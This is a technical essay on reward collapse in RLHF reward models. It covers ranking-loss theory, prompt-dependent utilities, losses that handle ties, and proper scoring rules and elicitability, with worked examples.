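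The bound on rewards matters more, because an ordinary reward model can output any number. Without a bound, the objective has no maximum. One prompt's scores could span a range of 20 and another's a range of 40, and both would contribute almost nothing to the loss. So the theorem doesn't show that unbounded scores end up with the same spread for every prompt. Their relative spacing is more predictable, because over a long range the narrowest gaps account for nearly all the loss, which makes the best spacing close to even. The best spacing over a short range is very different. Restricting the scores to an interval of length 1 instead of 4 gives the four responses scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The shape that all prompts share therefore depends partly on the output range the designer chooses.

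Finally, the network must be able to fit every ranking exactly, which is impossible if two people rank the same responses in different orders.

### The GPT-Neo experiment

The theorem describes the maximum of the objective but doesn't show that training a real network reaches that maximum. Song and colleagues therefore trained a reward model based on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights, on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They used 128 prompts with five responses each, or ten comparisons per prompt and 1,280 in all. After ten passes through the data (epochs), the reward distributions of different prompts had converged to nearly the same shape.

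Collapse can therefore happen to a real language model trained on real text, but the experiment's conditions favoured it. The network had about a million weights for every comparison and was trained on each comparison ten times. Ouyang and colleagues used roughly 260 times as many prompts and trained for one pass. A network trained on each ranking only once has much less opportunity to memorise it.

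Still, the number of passes can understate how much a network memorises. Ouyang's team saw overfitting within one pass over shuffled comparisons, probably because the network trained on the same response up to eight times.

Training for longer is also becoming more common. Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two epochs, and several models trained for more than one epoch also did well in reinforcement learning. These results suggest that a second pass is often harmless, but most of the benchmark checks only whether the best of four responses gets the highest score. A model could pass that test while its rewards drifted towards the same spacing for every prompt. Only one of the benchmark's six categories, the one with several correct answers, is more sensitive to spacing.

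### What early stopping does

Stopping early can avoid collapse, but the reason isn't obvious. Suppose every score can move freely and all scores start out equal. The gaps are all zero at first, so every comparison has the same influence. In a ranking of four, the best response wins three comparisons, the second wins two and loses one, and so on, which gives net pushes of +3, +1, −1 and −3. The scores therefore start to spread out evenly, then shift towards 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. This happens at the same rate for every prompt, so in this case stopping early would give every prompt the same intermediate scores.

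In a real network, differences between prompts come from the network's initial scores and from the weights that all prompts share. Suppose that true answers nearly always beat false ones in the training data, while comic and sentimental stories each win about half the time. A network that hasn't memorised individual rankings can lower its loss by scoring true answers far above false ones. Scoring one kind of story far above the other would be wrong in about half of the comparisons, so that gap stays small. With more passes over the data, the network can learn which story won each ranking, and the gap between the two stories' scores then grows.

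Early stopping preserves reward gaps that reflect how consistently one kind of response beats another. But it is imprecise because training stops at the same time for the whole dataset. By then, the network may have memorised some rankings and barely learned from others.

Reward models trained in the ordinary way seem to avoid full collapse. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) plotted the distributions of rewards for responses to individual prompts from three datasets of chat and safety requests, using 12 pairings of four language models with three reward models. The distributions were mostly smooth, with a few peaks, and some were skewed. For one pairing, the vast majority were skewed towards low rewards.

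Their method samples some responses to each prompt, estimates the prompt's reward distribution, and uses the estimate to decide which prompts should get more samples. With 120 samples per prompt on average, it typically beat an equal split in 54% to 62% of trials on AlpacaEval prompts, depending on the pairing. The method could win even if reward distributions didn't differ between prompts, because it can give extra samples to prompts whose first samples happened to score badly. The plots are therefore better evidence of such differences than the win rates.

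Even the plots don't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns responses that annotators ranked and the network memorised. A direct test would score the ranked responses in a released model's own training data and compare the lists of scores across prompts. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on the scores of new responses.

### Two peaks on mathematics problems

The two-peaked rewards that Faria and Smith found on grade-school mathematics problems look more like an effect of the loss. They show histograms for nine problems sampled at random from GSM8K, a standard test set, and the pattern appeared with all three reward models they used. For each problem, they fitted a mixture of two bell curves with different centres and widths. They suspect that Bradley–Terry training causes the two clusters, and that each cluster is bell-shaped because a network's output is the sum of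 very many small contributions.

This would make sense for a model that had memorised its training pairs, since every response would be either a winner or a loser. A new response has no such label, so the network has to predict its score from features that winners and losers tended to have, such as correctness, which could produce two peaks by itself.

The smoother distributions that Raman and colleagues found on chat prompts fit this explanation better, because an effect of the loss alone should appear there too. But the two teams used different reward models, which could also account for the difference. Plotting correct and incorrect solutions separately would be more informative. If the correct solutions to a problem still split into two clumps, correctness couldn't be the whole explanation.

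### Reward models that ignore the prompt

A reward model can also neglect the prompt by ignoring it when scoring responses, which is a different problem from reward collapse. In reward collapse, every prompt gets the same list of scores, but the prompt can still determine which response gets which score. For example, "Wellington" could score 1 when the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand and 0 when it asks for the capital of Australia. A model that scored responses only by length would ignore the prompt, but its rewards would still be widely spread for stories and close together for one-word answers.

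Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this second problem in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took response pairs from two datasets used to train the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B, replaced each pair's prompt with random other prompts, and measured the reward gap again. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

One explanation, which has something in common with reward collapse, is that each pair of responses usually appears under only one prompt, so a network can lower its loss by learning which response won without using the prompt. But a reward gap that stays the same across prompts isn't always a mistake. For example, neither a good story nor an unfinished one answers the New Zealand question, but it is still reasonable to prefer the good story.

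Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a part that also depends on the prompt. They choose the prompt-free part so that subtracting it makes the average predicted preference over prompts 50%. Suppose two prompts are equally likely for a pair, and the gaps under them are 3 and 1. The prompt-free part is then 2, leaving +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second. During training, they prioritize pairs with a small prompt-free part, and they report that this improves the reward model's accuracy on new data and the policies trained with it.

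Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used reward models to score solutions to mathematics problems with and without the question. Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution did, and it left the ranking of solutions much the same. In one test, they used a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when no reward model was used.

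These reward models still used the question when it was present. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the scores more than deleting the questions did, and on GSM8K, changing the numbers in a question had the largest effect of the three. This is probably because a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so deleting the question removes little information, while changing its numbers creates a contradiction.

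The reward models that Xu and colleagues tested learned from labels marking solutions or steps as correct or incorrect, so a ranking loss can't have caused their behaviour. Letting U vary with the prompt wouldn't necessarily fix it either. A network can often infer from the responses alone whether the prompt asked for a capital city or a story, so it could produce the required spacing without using the prompt.

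## Prompt-dependent utility functions and the shapes they can produce

If all prompts end up with the same rewards because they share one utility function, an obvious remedy is to give different prompts different functions. Song and colleagues replace U with U_x, which depends on the prompt x, so that training maximises

sum over prompts x of [ sum over pairs i < j of U_x(r_i(x) − r_j(x)) ].

A network that fully fits its training data still solves each prompt's bracket separately, but the solutions can now differ between prompts. Song and colleagues suggest U(z) = z for closed prompts, U(z) = −1/z for open-ended prompts and the log-sigmoid for prompts that mix the two.

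Collapse still happens within each prompt type. All open-ended prompts with eight responses share one list of rewards, and all closed prompts with eight responses share another. A developer can therefore get only as many shapes as there are different utility functions in use.

### Scores that push each other apart

Song and colleagues compare the rewards to electric charges. Each response's reward acts like a charge on a line from 0 to 1, and every charge repels every other. Two charges separated by a gap z repel each other with force U'(z), the slope of the utility function at z. The charges come to rest where the forces on them balance or where they reach an end of the line.

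With U(z) = z, the slope is 1 at every distance, so every push is equally strong. The second of four responses has one response above it pushing its reward down and two below it pushing its reward up, so its reward rises to 1. The third has two above it and one below, so its reward falls to 0. The four rewards are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0.

With U(z) = log z, the push between two responses is 1/z, where z is the gap between their rewards. The push grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so the two rewards can never be equal. Four responses settle at rewards of about 1, 0.72, 0.28 and 0. At those positions, the first response pushes the second down with a force of 3.62, because the gap between them is about 0.28. The other two push the second up with forces of 2.24 and 1.38, which add up to 3.62 and balance the push from the first.

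With U(z) = −1/z, the push is 1/z², as in Coulomb's law for electric charges, and the rewards are about 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0. The stronger the push at short range compared with long range, the more evenly the beads spread out.

When the number of responses is odd, U(z) = z does not determine the middle response's reward. With five responses, two comparisons push the third response's reward up and two push it down. These effects cancel at every value, so the reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The uniqueness argument in the previous section doesn't apply because it requires a strictly concave U, and U(z) = z is linear. A slightly curved function such as z^0.9 puts the middle response at 0.5.

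### The limit for many responses

For large numbers of responses, Song and colleagues describe the solution as a distribution. Let X and X' be two scores drawn independently from a prompt's reward distribution. Summing U over all the pairs is then nearly the same as taking an average over X and X', so the best distribution is the one that maximises

E U(|X − X'|).

Suppose U(z) = z, and let F(t) be the share of scores that are at most t. A point t lies between X and X' with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)), so the average gap is the integral of this probability from 0 to 1. Since F(1 − F) is at most 1/4, the average gap is at most 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only if F(t) = 1/2 for all t strictly between 0 and 1, which means half of the scores are 0 and half are 1.

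For power functions, the answer is a symmetric Beta distribution, written Beta(a, a), whose density at r is proportional to r^(a−1)(1 − r)^(a−1). If a is below 1, the scores crowd towards both ends. If a is 1, they are uniform, and if a is above 1, they form a hump in the middle. Song and colleagues prove these limits:

- U(z) = z^γ with γ between 0 and 1 gives Beta((1 − γ)/2, (1 − γ)/2).
- U(z) = log z gives Beta(1/2, 1/2).
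- U(z) = −z^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1 gives Beta((1 + γ)/2, (1 + γ)/2), which becomes the uniform distribution at γ = 1.

The logarithm belongs between the two families because (z^γ − 1)/γ approaches log z as γ shrinks to 0, and subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number doesn't change which rewards are best. A developer could therefore move smoothly from two clumps to an even spread by changing one number.

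The table compares five utilities. The last two columns show how many responses, out of a large number, would score above 0.9 and between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Utility | Four responses | Many responses | Above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Half at 1, half at 0 | 50% | 0% |
| log sigmoid(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Clumps at 0 and 1, the rest between | 41% | 5% |
| √z | 1, 0.82, 0.18, 0 | Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 31% | 8% |
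| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 20% | 13% |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Uniform | 10% | 20% |

The uniform limit for −1/z needs a separate argument because the average of 1/|X − X'| is infinite for any smooth distribution. With n evenly spaced scores, the sum of 1/gap over all pairs is roughly n² log n. If the density of the scores varies, the sum is roughly n² log n times the integral of the squared density, which is smallest when the density is constant.

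The other terms in the sum are smaller by a factor of only about log n, so the scores approach the uniform distribution very slowly. Physicists have studied the same problem as charges on a thin straight wire, which Maxwell discussed in one of his last papers. Amore and Jacobo (2018), in *Thomson problem in one dimension*, computed the resting positions of up to 2,000 charges and found that they were still a little sparser in the middle of the wire. This unevenness hardly matters for rewards, since even with four responses the gaps are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32.

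Raising γ above 1 doesn't produce new limiting shapes. *Generating Point Configurations via Hypersingular Riesz Energy with an External Field* (Hardin, Saff and Vlasiuk, 2016) restates an earlier theorem which implies that, on a straight segment, every repulsion of the form 1/distance^s with s ≥ 1 leads to the uniform distribution. The power family therefore can't produce a hump in the middle, which would suit a prompt with mostly mediocre responses and only a few excellent or terrible ones.

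### Why the log-sigmoid leaves clumps at the ends

The log-sigmoid's push is at most 1/2, even between two beads that touch, so several responses can end up with exactly the same score. Song and colleagues prove a lower limit on how many do so. Take the response at rank i out of n. The n − i responses below it each push it up with a force of at least U'(1), because no gap is wider than 1 and the push weakens with distance. The i − 1 responses above it each push it down with a force of at most U'(0). If

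(n − i) · U'(1) > (i − 1) · U'(0),

the upward push wins wherever the response sits, so its reward must be 1. For large n, this covers at least the top

U'(1) / (U'(0) + U'(1))

of responses, and by symmetry the same share at the bottom gets 0. For log sigmoid(z), U'(0) is 0.5 and U'(1) is 0.269, so the share is about 35%.

The true share is slightly higher. Solving numerically for the point where the pushes balance puts about 38% of responses at each end, with the other 23% spread almost evenly between them. With eight responses, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.76, 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, which is closer to the closed shape than to a blend of the two. With four responses, the rewards match the closed shape exactly.

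Stretching the function to log sigmoid(4z) gives eight responses rewards of about 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0 and 0, which looks much more like a mixture. The formula guarantees a share of only 3.5% at each end in this case, but the actual share for many responses is about 20%. So a developer who uses the log-sigmoid for mixed prompts, as advised, must also choose its scale, which affects the shape as much as the choice of function does.

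### The response-length experiment

Song and colleagues built their own dataset to test prompt-dependent utilities because most public preference datasets had noisy rankings and only a few responses per prompt, usually two. They used word count as the true reward, which made every ranking correct by definition.

The team took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, and randomly labelled each one open-ended or closed. They cut each question's answer to eight lengths. The lengths were nearly uniform between 10 and 80 words for open-ended questions, and mostly close to either 30 or 60 words for closed ones. To indicate the type, the team added a sentence to each question asking for an open-ended answer or for "either a short answer or a long answer". This produced 8,192 training questions, with 28 comparisons each, and 16 test questions.

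The reward model was DeBERTa V3 Base, a small language model from Microsoft, trained for 1,000 steps with a sigmoid at the output to keep scores between 0 and 1. The functions log z and −1/z are undefined at zero, and early in training the network often scores a worse response above a better one, which makes the gap z negative. The team therefore extended both functions continuously, using a constant of 0.1. For the log-sigmoid they used log sigmoid(4z).

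With a fixed utility, the rewards for closed and open-ended questions converged to the same shape in both the training and test sets. U(z) = z gave two clumps, and U(z) = −1/z gave an even spread. With U(z) = log sigmoid(4z), the top two responses got nearly the same reward, as did the bottom two, which agrees with the eight rewards calculated above. The prompt-aware version used z for closed questions, which gave two clumps, and −1/z for open-ended questions, which gave an even spread.

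The results for fixed losses are good evidence that collapse destroys information. Response lengths were distributed differently for the two kinds of question, so a network that scored each response in proportion to its length would have given them different reward distributions, but training with a fixed loss removed that difference in rewards.

The prompt-aware loss restored the difference, with rewards that matched the true lengths, because the researchers knew the type of each question and chose the function to suit it. The loss did not learn the difference from the responses, since both z and −1/z depend only on the ranking, and rankings look the same for open-ended and closed questions. Swapping the two functions would have produced two clumps of rewards for evenly spaced lengths and evenly spread rewards for clumped lengths.

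The results on the test questions show that the effect carries over to new prompts. A developer needs the type labels only during training, since the network can learn to recognise a prompt's type from its text. But recognising the type was easy here because every question contained a sentence that revealed it, unlike an ordinary request for an explanation of inflation.

The method also needs more than two responses per prompt. With a single pair, the fitted rewards are 1 and 0 whatever U_x is. Song and colleagues sketch an extension to pairwise comparisons, but for isolated pairs U_x could affect the rewards only through how the network generalises or through stopping before the fit is complete.

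### Seven right answers and one wrong one

The solution remains symmetric about 1/2 when U depends on the prompt, because each prompt uses a single utility function for all its pairs. The Beta limits have this symmetry because their two parameters are equal.

In the rainbow example, with seven right colours and "brown", a strict ranking with U(z) = z gives four responses a reward of 1 and four a reward of 0, so three correct colours score the same as "brown". This split minimizes the loss because it separates the most pairs. Putting four responses at each end separates 4 × 4 = 16 pairs by the full distance, while giving all seven correct colours a 1 and "brown" a 0 separates only seven.

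The utility that Song and colleagues recommend for closed prompts gives correct rewards only if about half the responses are right. On an easy question, it marks correct answers as wrong, and on a hard one, it marks wrong answers as correct. Since good language models usually answer closed questions correctly, this problem is likely to be common.

Open-ended prompts pose a milder form of the same difficulty. Aouad and colleagues, and Raman and colleagues, found that many of the reward distributions produced by working reward models were skewed towards low rewards, but no choice of U can give the ranked responses in the training data a skewed distribution.

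### Letting annotators record ties

A simpler solution to the rainbow example is to let the annotator record ties and leave the tied pairs out of training. The seven right answers are tied with one another, so only the seven comparisons with "brown" remain. The utility of each comparison increases as the right answer's score rises and the score of "brown" falls, so any increasing U gives the right answers a score of 1 and "brown" a score of 0.

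This works for any number of right and wrong answers, as long as there is at least one of each, and it needs neither a label on the prompt nor a special utility function. The reward distribution has two values because the annotator judged the seven answers equally good, which a strict ranking would not have recorded.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected rankings of this kind. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelling interface let contractors give several responses the same rank and encouraged them to do so when two seemed similar in quality. The team then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. So if contractors used ties consistently, the remaining comparisons were already enough for the ordinary log-sigmoid loss to give closed prompts two-valued rewards.

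Ties also help with open-ended prompts. Tied responses compare identically with every other response, so swapping their scores doesn't change the objective. If U is strictly concave, the solution is unique, so the tied responses must have equal scores. Two equally good stories then get the same reward, whereas a strict ranking would have forced their rewards to differ.

The spacing between groups still depends on how many responses each group contains. Suppose that two of eight stories are excellent, one is decent and five are poor. With U(z) = log z and tied pairs left out, the excellent stories get 1, the poor ones get 0 and the decent one gets 5/7, or 0.71. If the annotator had instead seen the same decent story with five excellent ones and two poor ones, it would get 2/7, or 0.29.

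Leaving out tied pairs also fails when every response is equally good, as when a prompt asks for the roll of an imaginary die. Every pair is a tie, so the prompt contributes nothing to the loss, and the six numbers get whatever scores the network gives them. To train the network to score them equally, the loss has to include the ties.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* does this with a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If the reward gap in favour of y is Δ, then

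P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + θe^(−Δ)),

where θ is at least 1. The probability that y' wins is the same formula with the sign of Δ reversed, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With θ = 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. A tie is most likely when Δ = 0, so each recorded tie pulls two scores together. This loss can therefore give all six die rolls the same reward, which no choice of U in the ranking objective can do.

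The paper also derives what happens if annotators must always pick a winner and choose at random when they see a tie. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind still gives equal responses equal rewards, but it makes the other gaps too small. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77. The error can't exceed log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. For data that lack ties, the paper proposes correcting the loss for this error, although a developer would have to know or guess θ.

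Near-ties seem to be common in real data. In one example from the paper, taken from human preference data collected by Anthropic, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. Annotators had to choose one, but ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two responses an average reward gap of only 0.003. However, the paper's experiments used tie labels from simulation or language models, not from people.

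Some developers remove near-ties altogether. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out samples with similar responses before training the reward model. Most of these samples contained only two or three responses. Removing a close pair avoids forcing its scores apart, but it leaves no other comparisons to show that both responses were good. When a tie is part of a longer ranking, comparisons with the other responses can show this.

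### Adding a term for each response

A loss can also break the symmetry by adding a term for each response's own score to the pairwise terms. The simplest such term in the objective is c · r_i. With U(z) = z and eight responses, the pairwise terms give the scores weights of 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, from the best response to the worst. Scores with positive weights go to 1 and those with negative weights go to 0. Setting c = 6 adds 6 to every weight, which makes the first seven positive and leaves the last at −1, so the result is "seven high, one low".

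In general, c = 2k − n gives a reward of 1 to the best k of n responses. But the developer then needs to know k, the number of correct answers, for every prompt. A developer who knows k and has the responses ranked could assign the 1s and 0s directly.

For smooth distributions, Hardin and colleagues prove a much more general result. In their version of the charge problem, an external field pulls the charges towards some places and away from others. Let ρ(r) be the density that the rewards should have. Translated into the terms used here, their theorem says that maximising

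(sum over pairs of −1/(r_i − r_j)) + 2n log n · (sum over responses of ρ(r_i))

makes the distribution of the scores approach ρ as n grows, whether or not ρ is symmetric.

The earlier approximation for −1/z explains why this works. If the scores have density f, the repulsion contributes about −n² log n times the integral of f², and the new term contributes about 2n² log n times the integral of fρ. The total is then −n² log n times the integral of (f − ρ)², plus a constant, which is highest when f equals ρ. For example, a density that rises linearly from 0 at the bottom of the range to 2 at the top requires an extra term of 4n log n · r_i. The convergence is again slow, so the match would be rough with four to nine responses.

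Song and colleagues leave open what they describe as an inverse problem, which is to find the utility function U that produces the reward distribution a developer wants. No utility function produces an asymmetric distribution. A symmetric distribution without clumps at 0 and 1 requires a function that is infinitely steep at zero, such as √z, log z or −1/z, because any concave function with a finite slope at zero and a positive slope at 1 leaves clumps. Beyond the Beta family, finding U for a given symmetric shape remains difficult.

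Hardin and colleagues' theorem makes the search for U less important, since one utility and a suitable extra term can approximate any reasonable density. But it also makes the weakness of the approach easier to see. Training reproduces the target density ρ that the developer writes into the loss, and the developer can't use the rankings to confirm that ρ was the right choice.

### Who labels the prompts

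Any scheme of this kind needs someone to decide each prompt's type, or its position on a scale. Labeling a prompt takes much less time than ranking several responses, so finding the time is probably a smaller obstacle than labeling accurately.

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence on how well a language model can do this. They had 86 people check 100 of the queries that GPT-4o had classified as open-ended, with three people judging each query. A majority judged 89 of the queries to be open-ended. For each of the other 11, two of the three people thought the query had a single, fairly definite answer, and the third disagreed.

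An error rate of about one in nine matters here because each error would give a closed prompt evenly spread rewards. The study also didn't check the queries that GPT-4o had classified as closed, so its results don't show how many open-ended prompts would get two-valued rewards by mistake. A better classifier wouldn't remove every error, since people disagreed about some queries.

Existing labels don't easily separate prompts with one right answer from prompts with many good ones. InstructGPT's contractors marked 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts as "closed domain", but this label means that the response should use only information given in the prompt. It covers tasks such as summarising an article, which can have many good summaries. The task categories don't separate the two types either, since the examples of "open QA" include both "What is the capital of California?" and "Who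 was the best human who ever lived?"

*Generation Space Size* (2025) tests automatic measures, such as the diversity of a model's responses, more systematically. Counting a prompt's acceptable responses is hard, but it is often easy to tell which of two prompts has more. A request for a poem or a story allows more responses than a request for a poem. The paper uses set operations such as union and intersection to build pairs of prompts whose correct order is known, then checks how often a measure ranks them correctly. This could identify the best measure for sorting prompts from closed to open-ended, but it would not determine which γ to use at each point on that scale.

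Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that Song and colleagues' method requires extra labelling to identify the question type in advance, and that it may fail for complex questions with both open and closed aspects. Their own loss instead learns a scale for each pair of responses.

The objection about mixed questions is more serious, because even a perfect label wouldn't resolve it. Suppose eight responses name a city as the capital of New Zealand and tell some stories about it. Three name Wellington and five name Auckland. An annotator who cares most about accuracy ranks the three correct responses first. With log sigmoid(4z), the worst correct response gets 0.80 and the best Auckland response gets 0.60. That gap is the same as the one between the best two Auckland responses, which differ only in their stories.

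## Proper scoring rules and what a loss can elicit

With a prompt-dependent utility function, the developer chooses the shape of the reward distribution and training reproduces it. To learn the shape from data instead, the developer needs a loss whose minimum depends on what people observed about the responses. The meteorologist Glenn Brier faced a similar problem in 1950, when he looked for a way to grade probability forecasts that forecasters couldn't exploit by misreporting their beliefs. Losses that meet this requirement are called proper scoring rules. Their theory also identifies features of a distribution that no loss can recover without also recovering others.

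### Grading a forecaster who believes 70%

A scoring rule S(P, y) is the loss for reporting the probability distribution P when the outcome turns out to be y. Write S(P, Q) for the average loss when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes Q has a higher expected loss after reporting anything else. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, which only reverses the signs.

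Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports a probability p. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)², so the expected loss is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), and setting the slope to zero again gives p = 0.7.

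A linear score sets the loss to 1 minus the probability given to what happened. The expected loss is then 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming that rain is certain rather than reporting 0.7.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier score | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the true belief) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
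| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The utility U(z) = z pushes rewards to 0 and 1 for much the same reason, since a linear function reaches its maximum at an end of its range. The linear score also fails for continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution can get a higher expected score by reporting a uniform distribution over a narrow interval around its peak.

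Weighting can make a proper rule improper. Suppose a developer triples the log score's penalty on dry days because false alarms are especially harmful. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 now does best by reporting 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or about 0.44. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should often learn unweighted probabilities first and account for the harms of different errors afterwards. If weighting makes extra information less valuable during training, the unweighted loss does at least as well for every later decision. Some weights don't meet this condition, and weighting can also be better when people struggle to turn probabilities into decisions. Similarly, developers who want two-valued rewards for closed prompts could learn the scores first and round them later.

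### Why every proper rule comes from a concave function

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a general recipe for proper scoring rules in 1971, building on work by John McCarthy. The recipe is easy to derive for a yes-or-no outcome.

For a fixed report p, the expected loss q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0) is a straight line in the forecaster's belief q. Each report has its own line, and the height of the lowest line at q is H(q), the smallest expected loss available to a forecaster with that belief. H is concave because it is the minimum of a set of straight lines.

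If the rule is proper, the best report for belief p is p itself, so the line for report p touches H at q = p. It can't go below H anywhere else, so it must be a tangent. Reading off its heights at q = 1 and q = 0 gives

S(p, y) = H(p) + H'(p)(y − p).

Conversely, any concave function H gives a proper loss when its tangents are used as the losses. Each tangent lies on or above H and touches it at the corresponding report, so reporting one's true belief minimizes expected loss.

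For the Brier score, H(q) = q(1 − q). At q = 0.7 the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent reaches 0.09 at q = 1 and 0.49 at q = 0, which are the Brier losses for a report of 0.7 when it rains and when it doesn't. For the linear score, H(q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q, and the line for a report of 0.7 touches it only at q = 0.5.

The gap between the tangent at p and the curve at q is the extra loss from reporting p while believing q. This gap, called a Bregman divergence, is (p − q)² for the Brier score and the KL divergence for the log score. Reporting 0.9 while believing 0.7 adds 0.04 to the loss under the Brier score and 0.15 under the log score. If H is strictly concave, the gap is positive whenever p and q differ, so the rule is strictly proper.

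With more than two outcomes, tangent planes replace the tangent lines. Savage called his own version of the result "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery state it rigorously and extend it to distributions over any kind of outcome.

The choice of H still matters when a model can't represent the truth exactly. H has the same curvature everywhere for the Brier score, but for the log score the curvature is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. The log score therefore puts much more weight on errors near certainty. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned models that predict distributions for data in tables and found that the proper rule used in training could affect how well the models did on other scores.

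### One loss for every prompt

Proper scoring rules also work when the distribution depends on an input x, such as a prompt. A network outputs a distribution over the outcome y for each x, and training minimises the average loss over pairs of x and y. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that if the rule is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest only when the network outputs the true distribution of y given x for essentially every x. They also prove the converse, that in general only strictly proper rules have this property.

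A fixed loss can give different prompts different distributions when their outcomes differ. In reward collapse, the loss is also fixed, but it uses only rankings, which look the same for every prompt.

This guarantee applies to expected loss, which a finite dataset only approximates. If each training prompt comes with one outcome and the network is large enough to fit them all, it can reach a Brier loss of zero by assigning probability 1 to each observed outcome. A proper loss doesn't prevent this memorisation, so developers still need several outcomes per prompt or a network that generalises across similar prompts.

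### Asking for a single statistic

A developer often wants only one number, such as a response's average rating. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a statistic elicitable if some loss S(x, y) has its lowest expected value only when the report x equals that statistic.

The mean is elicitable because reporting x = E[y] minimizes the expected value of the squared error (x − y)². Savage showed that, under mild conditions, every loss that elicits the mean has the Bregman form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ'(x)(y − x), where φ is convex. Squared error is the case φ(x) = x².

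Quantiles are elicitable too. For the quantile at level α, the loss is α for each unit by which the report falls short of the outcome and 1 − α for each unit by which it exceeds the outcome. Raising the report slightly then adds loss at a rate of 1 − α for every outcome below it and reduces loss at a rate of α for every outcome above it. These effects balance when a share α of the outcomes lies below the report. With α = ½, the loss is half the absolute error, which elicits the median. If five people rate a story 5, 2, 4, 1 and 5, the mean, 3.4, minimizes the total squared error, and the median, 4, minimizes the total absolute error.

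Choosing the wrong loss for a statistic can make a good forecaster look bad. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean each day, while a pessimist always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster won on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The asset's distribution was skewed, with a median less than half its mean, so absolute error penalised the informed forecaster for reporting the mean.

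### Why no loss elicits the variance alone

The variance is a natural measure of how spread out ratings are, but it isn't elicitable. Suppose every rating is 1 in one distribution and 5 in another. Both distributions have a variance of 0, but mixing them in equal parts gives a distribution with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.

Now suppose some loss S(v, y) elicited the variance. Reporting 0 would be the best choice for each of the two original distributions, so

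S(0, 1) < S(4, 1) and S(0, 5) < S(4, 5).

The expected loss under the mixture is the average of the losses at 1 and at 5, so averaging the two inequalities shows that reporting 0 also gives a lower expected loss than reporting 4 under the mixture. But the mixture's variance is 4, so no such loss exists.

The same argument gives a general test, which Gneiting credits to Osband. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable statistic, every mixture of them must have that value too, which means the statistic's level sets must be convex. The variance fails this test because a mixture's variance includes an extra term for the distance between the two means. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses this term to show that the variance isn't elicitable for any class that contains two distributions with equal variances and different means, along with a mixture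 of them.

The variance can still be elicited together with the mean, as *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) explains. A model reports two numbers, m₁ and m₂, and pays the loss

(m₁ − y)² + (m₂ − y²)².

The best reports, m₁ and m₂, are the averages of y and y², and the variance is m₂ − m₁². For the mixture above, the averages are 3 and 13, so the variance is 13 − 9 = 4. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) studies how to weight the two parts of such a loss. If the model can report the true pair, the weights don't change the best answer. In simulations where the model couldn't, setting one weight to zero often gave the best estimate of the target.

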